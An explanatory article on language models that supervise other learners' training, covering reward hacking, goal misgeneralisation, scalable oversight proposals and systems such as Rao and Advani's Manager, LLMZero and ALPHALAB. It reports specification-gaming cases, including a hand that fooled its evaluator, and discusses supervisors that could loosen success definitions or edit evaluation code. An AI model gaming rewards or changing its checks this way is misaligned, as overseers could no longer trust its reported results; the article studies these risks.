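# Language models as supervisors of other learning systems: how they monitor and adjust a learner, and what they cannot verify about its objective

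## The learner, its objective and the idea of scalable oversight

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can supervise the training of other machine-learning systems. The language model reads measurements from a training run, judges how the run is going and changes the run's settings, tasks or reward. The system being trained, called the learner, is often a small network that moves a robot or plays a game and writes no text. This kind of supervision is related to scalable oversight, the AI safety problem of how to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot check reliably or in sufficient quantity without help. How much assurance such a supervisor can give depends on what a learner's objective is and how training produces it.

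### A robot arm that learns by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. In *AI Training Manager*, Rao and Advani (2026) used it to train a simulated robot arm with two links and two joints. The arm moves in a plane and has to reach a target without touching a circular obstacle. Each attempt, or episode, starts with a random arm position, target and obstacle. It ends when the arm reaches the target safely, when it collides, or after 120 time steps.

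At every step the learner receives a *state*, here a list of 14 numbers: the sine and cosine of both joint angles, the positions of the target, the obstacle and the arm's tip, the obstacle's radius, the vector from tip to target, and the remaining clearance. It returns an *action*, here one velocity for each joint. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, in this case a neural network with two layers of 128 units. During training the policy produces a spread of possible velocities instead of a single one, so that the arm tries variations.

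The environment then returns a *reward*, a single number. Simplified, the arm's reward at step *t* is

$$r_t = w_p\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) + w_s S_t - w_c C_t - m_t$$

where $d_t$ is the distance from tip to target, $S_t$ is 1 if the arm has just reached the target safely and 0 otherwise, $C_t$ is 1 on a collision, and $m_t$ collects the charges for moving and for passing close to the obstacle. In the reference settings the weights are $w_p = 3$ for progress, $w_s = 5$ for safe success and $w_c = 5$ for collisions. The training algorithm looks for a policy with a high expected total reward per episode. A *training run* is the whole course of this search, in this case a million steps. At no point does the arm's network receive a description of the task in words. It gets 14 numbers and a score.

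### What people want, what the formula scores, what the learner pursues

The *intended objective* is what the people responsible want, which is an arm that reaches targets without hitting things. The *specified reward* is the formula above. The *learned objective* is the goal that best describes what the trained policy pursues, including in situations that never came up in training. Using the word "objective" here does not imply that the network has desires. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well, and they accept that several goals may fit the same behaviour.

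A poor choice of weights can make the specified reward favour a policy that serves the intended objective less well. Suppose a fast policy reaches the target in 60 per cent of episodes and collides in the other 40 per cent, while a cautious one reaches it in half and otherwise runs out of time. Under the reference weights, which give a bonus of 5 for reaching the target and a penalty of 5 for a collision, the fast policy earns an average of 1 point per episode and the cautious one 2.5, counting only those two terms. In one of their deliberately bad settings, Rao and Advani raised the bonus to 10 and cut the penalty to 1. The fast policy then earns 5.6 and the cautious one 5.0, so the ranking reverses even though the intended objective is the same. This is why Rao and Advani define success separately, as reaching the target without a collision, and keep that definition fixed when the weights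 change.

A small mistake in the progress term can reward the wrong movement. As written, the distances cancel over an episode so that only net approach counts, and swinging back and forth earns nothing. Suppose a designer instead rewards every approach and subtracts nothing for retreat. An arm that alternately swings 0.1 units towards the target and back makes 60 approaches in 120 steps, earning 60 × 0.1 × 3 = 18 points before movement penalties. Finishing earns only 5 points and ends the episode, so a good training algorithm will tend to find the swing.

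*Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, occurs when a learner scores highly on the specified reward in a way that defeats the intended objective. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around 60 cases in *Specification gaming*. In one, a robotic arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but it earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. In another, a boat in a racing game circled to hit the same point-scoring green blocks repeatedly and never finished the race. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar problem for learners that are themselves language models, where feedback may reward the appearance of correctness instead of a completed task.

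If the arm's reward is correct but the target always lies in the upper right of the plane during training, a policy that reaches for the target and one that reaches for the upper right collect exactly the same reward. When the target later moves to the lower left, the arm may still steer round the obstacle to the upper right, where there is no target. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a learner competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct. Rao and Advani's random targets rule out this particular coincidence, but randomisation only helps with features that somebody thought to randomise.

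Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the effect in small game-playing networks. In their version of the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they placed it elsewhere, the learner generally ignored it and ran to the end. A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the learner still acts competently. An arm that jams or flails when the target moves has also failed to generalise, but it has not pursued a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues treat that as a different and often milder failure, since flailing rarely achieves anything coherent.

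Researchers use different terms for these gaps. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced *outer alignment*, for the match between the programmers' intention and the specified objective, and *inner alignment*, for the match between the specified objective and the one inside the learned system. Strictly, inner alignment applies to learners that themselves carry out some form of optimisation, which the arm's small network probably does not. *Goal misgeneralisation* fits the arm better because researchers define it by behaviour. Langosco and colleagues use "intended objective" for the training reward itself, which may confuse readers of the original papers but is harmless in their experiments, where the reward is correct by construction.

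*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation can both occur in one learner. A learner can also simply learn badly. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) list sparse rewards, poor settings and too little exploration among the reasons why behaviour can fall short of a correct reward. Anyone who wants to intervene needs to tell these cases apart because the remedies differ. Better reward weights can fix reward hacking, but they help much less with goal misgeneralisation, where the reward was right and the training situations were too uniform to separate the intended goal from the one learned. Greater competence can also do harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a learner plans towards a wrong goal, improving its model of the world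 makes it better at pursuing that goal.

### Why human checking runs short

The obvious safeguard is to have people watch the learner. The arm trains for a million steps, with at most 120 per episode, so there are at least 8,333 episodes to watch. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 23 hours for a single run of a toy problem, and researchers repeat runs with different settings and random seeds. Even when the number of exploratory actions is manageable, a learner may take them too fast for people to judge, as Amodei, Olah and colleagues observed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016).

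Evaluators may lack the expertise to judge an outcome. Leike and colleagues give machine code, folded proteins and a new gene in an existing ecosystem as examples of outcomes that unaided people cannot evaluate, because they are technical, complex or slow to show their effects. Evaluators may also have a bad view of the outcome. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the human evaluator thought the hand had grasped it.

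A lack of expertise hardly limits oversight of the robot arm, since a few lines of code can check for collisions indefinitely. But code detects only what someone has defined, so a jerky motion that would wear out a real joint still passes the test for safe success.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to get harder as the gap in capability between overseer and system widens, especially at machine scale and speed. They therefore plan to use AI systems for part of the oversight. They also distinguish between getting good oversight of a given piece of behaviour and working out on which tasks a learner needs that oversight. For example, even a perfect judgement of how the arm behaves with upper-right targets would not show how it behaves with lower-left ones.

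### Scalable oversight from 2016 to 2022

Amodei and colleagues set out scalable oversight as one of five practical research problems. Their example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones. Asking the staff whether they have lost anything is a good check, but nobody can do it for every object on the floor. In this form of the problem, people can make a reliable judgement, but it is practical to do so only occasionally. The main proposal was *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, in which the learner observes its true reward on a small fraction of episodes and must learn which more readily available signals, such as visible dirt, predict it. As a first experiment, they suggested showing the reward on a random 10 per cent of episodes in a simple balancing task.

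"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also proposed hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent makes a few abstract decisions and delegates the details to sub-agents, which it trains with synthetic rewards. Of the early proposals, this looks most like a language model supervising a small controller. A footnote in the paper warns that the sub-agents may act against the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent may act against people's.

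Two proposals from 2018 aimed to extend human judgement further. One, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), has two AI systems answer a question and then take turns arguing before a human judge in a zero-sum game. In the paper's example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks, and they continue until the judge can settle the last remaining point. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds and both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited powers can decide far more than by inspecting answers alone. In complexity theory terms, the judge goes from deciding problems in NP, whose solutions can be checked quickly, to deciding problems in PSPACE, which includes perfect play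 in any competitive game of reasonable length. Whether the claim holds for human judges is an empirical question. Theoretical work continues, and *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) analyses the game for superintelligent debaters.

Later that year, Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling*, in which a second network learns the reward from human feedback, replacing a hand-written formula. Where people cannot judge the outcome alone, an agent they trained earlier on an easier task (agent *k* − 1) helps them evaluate agent *k* as it trains. To train an agent to write novels, for instance, they would first train assistants to summarise the plot and check the grammar. This works only if evaluating is easier than producing, and the proposal leaves open whether small errors grow from one level to the next. The evaluation must also cover every aspect of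 the outcome, because the next agent may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to test such methods in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They define scalable oversight as supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance, when good human judgement may be unavailable as well as expensive. Their test design, *sandwiching*, uses tasks on which a model knows more than ordinary participants but less than experts. The participants try to get dependable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then grade the result. A first trial with a chat assistant was encouraging. The experts matter because, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) observes, tasks that call for scalable oversight are by definition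 ones that people struggle to evaluate, which makes it hard to verify that any method works.

The robot arm illustrates the 2016 problem but has little to do with the 2022 one. The later methods also suit it poorly. The 2022 trial used a language model that answers questions in text, whereas a network that outputs two joint velocities cannot give arguments or explain a choice. Irving and colleagues consider robots, but their method would need one debate per action, or a million debates per run for the arm. A learned predictor of human verdicts would have to decide nearly all of them.

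### People, supervising model, learner

When a language model supervises the arm's training, there are three roles. *People* have an intended objective in mind. They describe the task, define success, and decide which settings the supervisor may change and by how much. The *supervising model* reads telemetry (measurements such as losses, rewards and success rates) and adjusts the settings within those limits. The *learner* is the network being trained. In Rao and Advani's design, an ordinary training algorithm still updates the learner's weights, and the supervising model cannot change the weights or the task objective.

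CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares specification problems to the principal–agent problems of economics, in which someone delegates a task to an agent whose understanding or incentives differ from their own. Using a language model as a supervisor creates two delegations. People's intention can be lost when they translate it into instructions for the language model, and again when the model translates those instructions into settings and scores for a network that cannot process written instructions.

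Some writers call the supervising model a "strategist". The word is not a standard term, and designs that might go by it do quite different things:

- Some adjust training. Rao and Advani's "Manager" changes learning rates, exploration and reward weights during a run, and the "coach" in *Learning to Play Blackjack* (2026) decides when a learner may move on to the next stage of a curriculum.
- Others give plans or advice. Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, use a "strategic controller" that picks which of four finished skills each game character should use, and nothing about those skills changes as a result.
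- A further group writes or scores rewards. The language model in *MLREF* (2026) selects reward components and proposes weights for them, and the one in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds critical moments in past behaviour, corrects the actions and assigns rewards.

Many systems fit more than one of these categories. *MAESTRO* (2025) combines a curriculum of tasks with reward templates whose parameters a language model fills in. *EPO* (2025) reverses the usual arrangement by training the model that supplies strategies and keeping the model that receives them fixed. The important distinction is which parts of the process the language model controls, and a system's label is a poor guide to that.

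Most of these designs were built to improve performance. Rao and Advani wanted to rescue training runs from bad settings, and they state that their limits on the supervisor are not a formal safety guarantee. Hösch and colleagues measured win rates and how human the opponents seemed to players. Good results on these measures are decent evidence that a language model can help a learner score better. Its value as safety oversight needs separate evidence, because a learner can score well while pursuing the wrong objective. The arm that heads for the upper right, for example, has an excellent success rate as long as the target stays there.

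## Adjusting a training run while it is under way

People usually choose the settings for a training run before it starts. These include the learning rate (how far each update moves the network's weights), how strongly training favours varied actions, and how much each part of the reward counts. If the settings are bad, people may find out only after hours or days of computing. They then work out what went wrong, change the settings, and either start again or resume from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the network).

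Automatic adjustment during a run is older than language models. A schedule can lower the learning rate over time, and early stopping can end a run once results on unseen data get worse. Population-based training runs many learners side by side, ranks them by score and randomly alters their settings. All of these methods follow rules written in advance. *Interactive Training* (Zhang, Lu and Deng, 2025) presents an open-source framework for looser control, in which a server passes messages between a live run and its supervisor, which can be a human expert or an AI agent. Rao and Advani use a language model, their "Manager", as the supervisor and strictly limit what it can do.

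### From telemetry to a checked command

At regular intervals the Manager receives a written account of the run. For the robot arm, this includes the current recipe, the state of the latest update, results from up to 200 recent training episodes, and success and collision rates on a fixed set of easy, medium and hard scenes. The trainer tests these scenes twice, once with the policy's average action and once with the random variation used in training. The account also includes a decision history, which lists the Manager's earlier interventions, the result it expected from each and the measurements taken afterwards.

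Rao and Advani put a good deal of human expertise into the prompt. They tell the model to look for trends over at least two evaluations, because single results are noisy. They also tell it that a change in reward weights usually takes two or three intervals to show an effect, and that it should not repeat a failed intervention unless the current telemetry gives a concrete reason to expect a different result.

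Each decision then passes through three stages:

$$z_t = M_{\text{reason}}(g, q, A_t, c_t)$$
$$\hat{a}_t = M_{\text{compile}}(z_t, A_t, S)$$
$$a_t = V(\hat{a}_t, A_t, S)$$

In the first stage, a large language model, GPT-5.4, receives general guidance on this type of training ($g$), the task description ($q$), the controls it may currently use ($A_t$) and the state of the run ($c_t$), which covers telemetry, recipe and history. It returns $z_t$, which contains a diagnosis, a single decision and a prediction of the decision's effect. It can always decide to do nothing. In the second stage, a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, rewrites the decision as a structured command $\hat{a}_t$ in a required format $S$. Its instructions forbid it to diagnose the run again and require it to return "no action" if the decision is ambiguous. In the third stage, an ordinary program, $V$, checks the command, and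 the trainer carries out the result, $a_t$.

The program keeps each permitted control within a fixed range for the whole run and limits how far one intervention can move it. Suppose the collision penalty must stay between 1 and 50, and one intervention can at most double it. The program would reject a jump from 1 to 10, and the Manager would need four interventions to get there. This limits the damage a bad decision can do before new measurements arrive. The program also rejects controls that are not on the list. A command in the wrong format gets one retry, and if that fails too, the trainer changes nothing.

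The Manager's permitted operations include rolling back the arm's policy to an earlier checkpoint after a sustained drop in performance. The current recipe stays in place, so the rollback does not bring back settings that may have caused the drop. The Manager used a rollback only once in the logged robot-arm interventions.

The formula also shows that the checking program cannot test whether the diagnosis fits the run, because the telemetry $c_t$ is an input to the first stage only. An order to reduce exploration passes if the new value is within the limits, even if the arm is already exploring too little. Rao and Advani say that the program only enforces the boundary of the Manager's authority. A wrong diagnosis first shows up in later measurements, which the Manager itself has to interpret.

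Training continues while the language models work. The trainer sends each request ahead of time and applies the answer at the next suitable point. Because the answer is based on a slightly old snapshot, the trainer checks again that operations such as rollback are still allowed before applying it. In the language-model experiment described below, the trainer discards any answer that takes more than 500 training steps to arrive.

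### Two bad recipes for the robot arm

To test the Manager, Rao and Advani made a working training recipe worse in two opposite ways. The aggressive version makes large updates, explores heavily and barely penalizes collisions. The conservative version makes tiny updates, explores little and penalizes collisions severely. For each version, they trained the arm with three random seeds, both with the settings fixed and with the Manager adjusting them. They gave the Manager the same instructions and controls for both versions and did not tell it which one was in use.

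The table gives the main settings and, in the last row, the final result (the average rate of safe success on held-out test episodes). Where the Manager controlled the settings, the table shows the values it chose across the three runs.

| | Healthy | Aggressive, fixed | Aggressive, with Manager | Conservative, fixed | Conservative, with Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.00019–0.00095 | 0.00003 | 0.00022–0.00094 |
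| Exploration coefficient | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.0014–0.005 | 0.001 | 0.00025–0.001 |
| Bonus for safe success | 5 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 3–5 |
| Penalty for a collision | 5 | 1 | 10 | 25 | 25–35 |
| Safe success | 0.695 | 0.121 | 0.764 | 0.413 | 0.705 |

Under the fixed aggressive recipe, the arm collided in more than 80 per cent of episodes. The Manager cut the learning rate to between a third and a sixteenth of its starting value, reduced exploration below the healthy level and raised the collision penalty tenfold. It did not change the success bonus.

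In the earlier example, with a bonus of 10 and a penalty of 1, a fast policy that often collides scored higher than a cautious one. With a penalty of 10, the fast policy scores only 2.0 points per episode against 5.0 for the cautious one, so the specified reward again favours the policy people would prefer. The Manager also changed other settings, so the experiment does not show how much of the recovery came from the change in reward.

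In the conservative runs, the Manager mainly enlarged the updates. It did not restore exploration or relax the collision penalty, though an obvious fix would have included both, and the arm still learned to reach its targets. This is decent evidence that the model was responding to the run rather than moving every setting back towards a textbook value.

The recoveries are much larger than the variation between seeds, which was 0.02 to 0.04. The lead over the healthy recipe is less certain. With only three seeds per condition, the difference between 0.764 and 0.695 could be luck, and 0.705 is too close to 0.695 to count as a lead.

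Rao and Advani also checked the Manager's predictions. Of the 114 expected effects of individual changes that they could assess in the robot-arm runs, 84 appeared in full, 28 in part and 2 not at all. Across both of their experiments, with 171 calls to the Manager, the shares were 73.1, 22.7 and 4.2 per cent. They point out that these are not independent successes, because one decision can change several settings and the same later curve can confirm several expectations. The counts also lack a baseline. Some predictions are easy, such as fewer collisions after a tenfold increase in the penalty, and nobody measured how often equally easy predictions would come true if they were made without any understanding of the run.

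### An overfitting language model, and a simpler remedy

The other experiment used a small language model as the learner. Rao and Advani trained it for 10,000 steps on 2,000 short stories, a tenth of the normal training set, so that it would overfit, or memorise its training stories and get worse at predicting new ones. The model also had a side task of telling whether a story contains dialogue. With a fixed recipe, the loss (prediction error) fell to 0.118 on the training stories but ended at 1.971 on unseen stories. With the Manager, the loss on unseen stories ended at 0.900, 54.3 per cent lower.

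In one representative run, the Manager changed nothing at first, while predictions on unseen stories were still improving. When the gap between the two losses began to widen, it reduced the weight of the dialogue task, which the network had almost mastered. The overfitting continued, so it turned to two standard countermeasures: dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. It reviewed the learning rate throughout.

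This is a sensible sequence, but early stopping might have done as well. The loss on unseen stories fell before it rose, so keeping the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have avoided the collapse without using a language model. The 54.3 per cent figure compares only the final losses, so it does not show whether the Manager beats early stopping. Rao and Advani themselves consider a purpose-built controller simpler, cheaper and probably more reliable than a language model when people know in advance what the failure is, how to detect it and how to respond, but they did not run one for comparison.

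Their argument for the Manager is that writing a rule for every combination of problems becomes unwieldy in long runs with many objectives and signals. They have not tested it on such runs. Their networks were small, and they induced every failure themselves, so the results don't show how the Manager would handle the mix of faults that arises naturally, which is harder to diagnose.

The list of permitted controls also limits the Manager. A shortage of stories directly caused the overfitting, but the Manager could not change the size of the training set, so it could only address the effects. A person in charge of the same run might have added data.

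### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Rao and Advani's Manager mostly cannot undo its past decisions. *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a project from Amazon, lets a language model return to an earlier checkpoint and try other settings from there. The learners are also language models, mainly the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, trained with reinforcement learning on chemistry, biomedical questions, music theory and general science.

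LLMZero organises the search as a tree. Each node is one phase of training with its own settings, and each branch continues from a checkpoint of the phase above it. A path from the root to the end of a branch is a complete training recipe whose settings change from phase to phase. A search algorithm chooses where to extend the tree, balancing branches with high scores against branches it has hardly explored. The search is limited to 16 phases per task.

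At each extension a language model called the proposer does four things:

1. It diagnoses the previous phase from summaries and plotted curves.
2. It proposes new settings, often changing several together.
3. It picks the checkpoint from which to continue, or decides to start from scratch.
4. It works out how long the new phase should last.

Every 15 minutes while the phase runs, a second component, the early stopper, compares the phase's curves with those of the best run so far and stops the phase if it looks unlikely to beat that run. The early stopper cut short 62.1 per cent of all phases, which saved an estimated 40 to 60 per cent of the computing time.

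The best chemistry recipe illustrates the diagnoses. During its second phase, the learner's answers grew from 1,630 to 2,278 tokens and its drift from a reference model increased sixteenfold, but its score on the validation questions, which were set aside to guide the search, did not improve correspondingly. The proposer multiplied the penalty on drift by five and halved the learning rate, and the score rose from 31.0 to 33.2 per cent. The next phase allowed longer answers, and the score fell slightly. The proposer then found that the learning signal had become too weak. It raised the learning rate again and had the learner make more attempts at each question, and the score rose to 35.6 per cent.

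The proposer also makes mistakes that no check on ranges would catch. On the music task, it responded to fast early progress by tightening five settings at once to stabilise the run, and the score fell from 70.0 to 67.2 per cent. Later it attributed a stall in learning to updates that had become too cautious, and it loosened the settings. The score rose to 83.0 per cent and, after one more phase, to 87.0. With a tree of checkpoints, a wrong diagnosis wastes one phase of training instead of the whole run.

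Fang and colleagues checked the diagnoses behind their four best recipes against the training records and found every observation in them correct. Of the 13 changes in those recipes, 11 improved the validation score. These figures somewhat overstate the proposer's reliability, because the search had already selected the recipes for their high scores and the failed branches are not counted. An accurate observation can also lead to a wrong explanation, as happened in the music run.

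LLMZero raised the untrained starting model's scores on test questions in all four subjects, from 16.9 to 40.5 per cent in chemistry, 51.4 to 82.2 in music, 31.6 to 42.6 in biomedicine and 53.6 to 58.5 in general science. In every subject, its scores were also higher than those from a grid search of eight full runs with different fixed settings, by 6 to 15 per cent in relative terms.

A language model may not need to watch every run. Fang and colleagues applied the finished music recipe unchanged to the other subjects. It scored 41.3 per cent in chemistry, slightly better than the recipe made for chemistry, and 58.3 per cent in general science, almost the same as the recipe made for that subject. It fell well behind only in biomedicine, with 36.2 per cent against 42.6. A good schedule can evidently transfer between similar learners with equally large datasets, but nobody knows beforehand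 where it will fail.

The language model's reading of the telemetry does improve the result. In a smaller experiment on music questions, Fang and colleagues hid everything from the model except the reward, and the learner's final score dropped from 61.5 to 49.5 per cent. A stronger model also helps. The learner scored 61.5 per cent with Claude Opus 4.8 as proposer and early stopper, 55.5 with Sonnet 4.6, and 39.5 with Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three. Ordinary training without any search gave 44.0. The test had just 200 questions, so the gap between Haiku and ordinary training may be noise, but supervision by Haiku clearly brought no improvement.

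Even strong models regularly confused two measurements with similar names, the share of policy updates that the training algorithm clips, which concerns the size of the learning steps, and the share of answers that end too early because they hit the length limit. Confusing them leads to the wrong remedy, so Fang and colleagues wrote explanations of 12 measurements into the prompt.

Supervising all four subjects cost only $48 in language model fees. A general-purpose agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, which planned its own steps and kept its full conversation in context, cost $3,545 and did slightly worse over a similar number of training phases. Computing is the main expense, at roughly 4,200 to 10,000 GPU-hours per subject.

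Nine of the 19 chemistry subtasks stayed at zero under every method. Several of them require the learner to write a valid molecule in a text notation called SMILES, which the 4-billion-parameter model could not do. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so it cannot help when there are none. The headline score of 40.5 per cent leaves out a family of six such subtasks. Averaged over all 19, the best recipe scored 28.5 per cent. A supervisor that can only adjust the recipe, for example by changing the learning rate, cannot make up for an ability that the learner lacks.

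### Supervisors with wider authority

Other designs let the language model change far more than the recipe. *ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Morgan Stanley system that runs whole research campaigns. Given a dataset and an objective in plain language, the system analyses the data, builds its own evaluation and runs up to 50 experiments, for instance to find the best small language model that can be trained in 20 minutes. A "Strategist" proposes the experiments and "Workers" write the code. A "Supervisor" steps in when more than 40 per cent of recent experiments have failed.

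The Supervisor reads the error logs, looks for a common cause and edits a file of background knowledge that every agent receives. The system records each edit so that people can trace and undo it. In one campaign, over 45 per cent of the first 15 experiments failed because the Workers' code expected its inputs in a different form from the one the test program used. The Supervisor added a note on the correct form, and within three experiments the failure rate fell below 10 per cent. In another campaign, it documented functions that a new software version had removed. That stopped those errors, but other problems kept the failure rate at 55 per cent.

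This is supervision of a research process more than of a single learner, and only crashes trigger it. An experiment that runs smoothly but optimises the wrong quantity does not count as a failure. Hogan and colleagues call a correct evaluation the most important property of such a system, because with a wrong metric every experiment pursues the wrong objective and the errors build up unnoticed.

One safeguard is to divide the work among three language models. The first builds the evaluation, the second looks for flaws without seeing the first one's reasoning, and the third writes and runs tests. In a traffic-forecasting campaign, the second model found that the data could, in one case, include the values the learner was supposed to predict, and that one error measure used the wrong seasonal period. The first model corrected both errors.

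The safeguard still depends on the quality of the models. When Hogan and colleagues put a smaller model, GPT-5.1-mini, in charge of a language-model campaign, it never computed the main metric correctly. It ran 33 experiments, with scores ranging from zero to infinity, and identified the problem in its notes only after the budget was used up.

The agents can also change the evaluation code after the experiments begin. In another campaign, a Worker accidentally broke the program that runs the evaluation, and every later experiment crashed on launch. The Supervisor found the faulty line and correctly repaired it, but too late to save the campaign. An agent that can repair the evaluation can also change what it measures, and a change that lets experiments finish without errors would not trigger the 40 per cent rule.

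doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), a company's report on its own early results, goes further into the learner itself. An AI agent reads the internal state of a neural network during training, works out what the network is failing to learn, and changes the data, the training objective, the update rule or the architecture. It often does this by writing a small program and inserting it into the network as an extra layer. Ordinary training then continues around the new layer and determines, among other things, how much the network relies on it.

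In one experiment the learner was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained on classical algorithms such as sorting. It handled inputs of the sizes it had seen in training but failed on sizes in between, and twice as much training did not help. The agent had authority to change the architecture, and the layers it added raised accuracy on the in-between sizes from 33 to 79 per cent.

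In a different experiment, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both the supervising agent and the learner, and it raised its score on two mathematics contests from 64 to 71 per cent. doubleAI expects that models will train and redesign themselves, with people setting "only the goal and the rules".

### Who controls the final test

Rao and Advani's Manager could change much of the specified reward that the arm trained on, for example by raising the collision penalty from 1 to 10. But it could not change the definition of safe success or the scenes in the final test, which people had fixed, and it adjusted training towards them.

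The arm reached its target safely in about three quarters of test episodes (0.764), and this result is meaningful because the Manager had no way to make those episodes easier. If the Manager could also decide how close the arm must get to count as reaching the target, doubling that distance would raise the success rate at once without any change in the policy, and the decision history would record a successful intervention. The language model could do this without intending to cheat, just by trying the setting and seeing the success rate rise.

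Limits on individual settings keep a bad decision small and make it easier for people to reconstruct what happened. They would not help much if the definition of success were one of those settings, because a series of small, permitted changes could still relax it.

Even a fixed measure is imperfect, and using it to guide training can make it less reliable. LLMZero selects its recipes by their validation score and uses a separate set of test questions, hidden from the search, to check whether the improvement is real. In the third phase of the general-science run, the learner's answers lost most of their variety, and the validation score rose slightly while the hidden test score fell. The validation score alone would have given the proposer no reason to intervene, but it detected the loss of variety in the telemetry and relaxed the settings that had caused it. The test score then regained much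 of what it had lost, though it did not get back above its earlier peak.

The robot-arm experiments have a similar safeguard, since the scenes in the Manager's telemetry are separate from the held-out scenes that decide the final result. However, both sets come from the same simulator, so they share any regularities its designers built in. If the arm had learned to exploit one of these, both scores would still look fine. To check for this, the Manager would have needed control over the learner's tasks, but it was not permitted to change where targets and obstacles were placed.

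## Directing a learner with plans, advice and chosen tasks

A language model can direct what a learner attempts without changing the learning rate or other settings. It can pick the skill a game character uses next, write a plan, suggest a move or choose the practice problems. Depending on the design, its mistakes may affect only half a second of play or may stay in the learner's weights.

### Steering systems that are no longer learning

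Hösch and colleagues built a two-against-two game in which a team wins by occupying a zone for 8 seconds in total and loses half its progress whenever an opponent kills one of its characters. Before any match, they trained four small networks with different rewards for 10 million steps each. One network moves to the zone, one fights, one defends the zone from inside, and one retreats to collect health.

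About twice a second, a language model (Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters) receives a description of the match and returns two numbers that assign a skill to each character. The description reduces most measurements to rough labels, such as high, medium or low health. The prompt forbids reasoning to keep answers fast. The networks for the chosen skills act 12.5 times a second, so each choice covers about six actions.

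A bad choice does not change the networks, and the model can correct it half a second later. But Hösch and colleagues suspect that the model sometimes switches too early, and that a switch can put a network in situations that were not in its training. The model also gets no information about how well a character is carrying out its skill.

The team won 67.0 per cent of 1,000 matches against a single network trained on the whole game, which won 19.2 per cent. Against hand-written rules that choose among the same four tactics, it won 46.4 per cent and lost 51.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Since the fixed rules did at least as well, much of the advantage over the single network probably comes from dividing the game into skills rather than from the language model's choice of tactics. The language model did better than the rules against people, winning 25.6 per cent of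 90 matches compared with 13.3 per cent.

*STAR-PólyaMath* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls on the supervising model much less often. Its system solves competition mathematics problems with three language models, and an ordinary program decides which of them acts next. The Reasoner writes the solution step by step, and the Verifier checks each step. The Meta-Strategist steps in mainly when a computation runs out of time, when the other two still disagree after a set number of rounds, or when one of them proposes giving up the plan. It can let the work continue, send it back to an earlier step, approve a new plan or abandon the problem. It can also switch off code execution if the Reasoner keeps running calculations instead of working out an argument.

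The Meta-Strategist doesn't train the Reasoner. Its advantage is memory, because it keeps one conversation for the whole problem while the program resets the others. One problem asked for the largest constant for which an inequality always holds. GPT-5.5 on its own found the correct answer in one of eight runs, and a typical wrong answer was 3/4. Inside the system, the Reasoner also settled on 3/4 and ran out of time three times. After the third failure, the Meta-Strategist concluded that 3/4 was wrong, not just hard to prove, and ruled out any further plan based on it. The next plan led to the correct answer, 1/2.

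Wu and colleagues measured the Meta-Strategist's effect using the cheaper GPT-5.2 in all roles. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the score fell from 75.0 to 33.3 per cent when they removed the Meta-Strategist. It fell to 25.0 per cent when they kept the Meta-Strategist but wiped its memory between interventions, which was no better than removing it. These figures are rough because the Olympiad has only six problems, which they ran four times each. On the 2025 Putnam competition, removing the Meta-Strategist made no difference to the score.

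A poorly matched supervisor can also do harm. With GPT-5.5 in all three roles, the system scored 93.8 per cent on MathArena Apex 2025, a set of 12 very hard problems. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced it as Meta-Strategist, the score dropped to 58.3 per cent, below the 80.2 per cent that GPT-5.5 achieves alone. This is possibly because only the Meta-Strategist can change the plan, so if it wrongly rules out the correct approach, nothing else in the system can overrule it.

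### Guidance for the learner to absorb

*Strategic Planning* (Ruiz Luyten, Berthon and Van Der Schaar, 2025) uses a language model before learning begins. Its "Strategist agent" writes several alternative plans for a task, breaks them into steps and turns the steps into rewards for the learner. In the paper's example, a resource-gathering task, one plan might be to collect resources directly and another to build infrastructure first.

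Ruiz Luyten and colleagues treat a strategy as a probability distribution over policies. A vague strategy such as "gather resources" leaves almost every sensible policy open, so it gives little guidance. A very detailed one narrows the search, but helps only if the remaining policies are good. Their method is designed to balance the two. They report that learning converges significantly faster than with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

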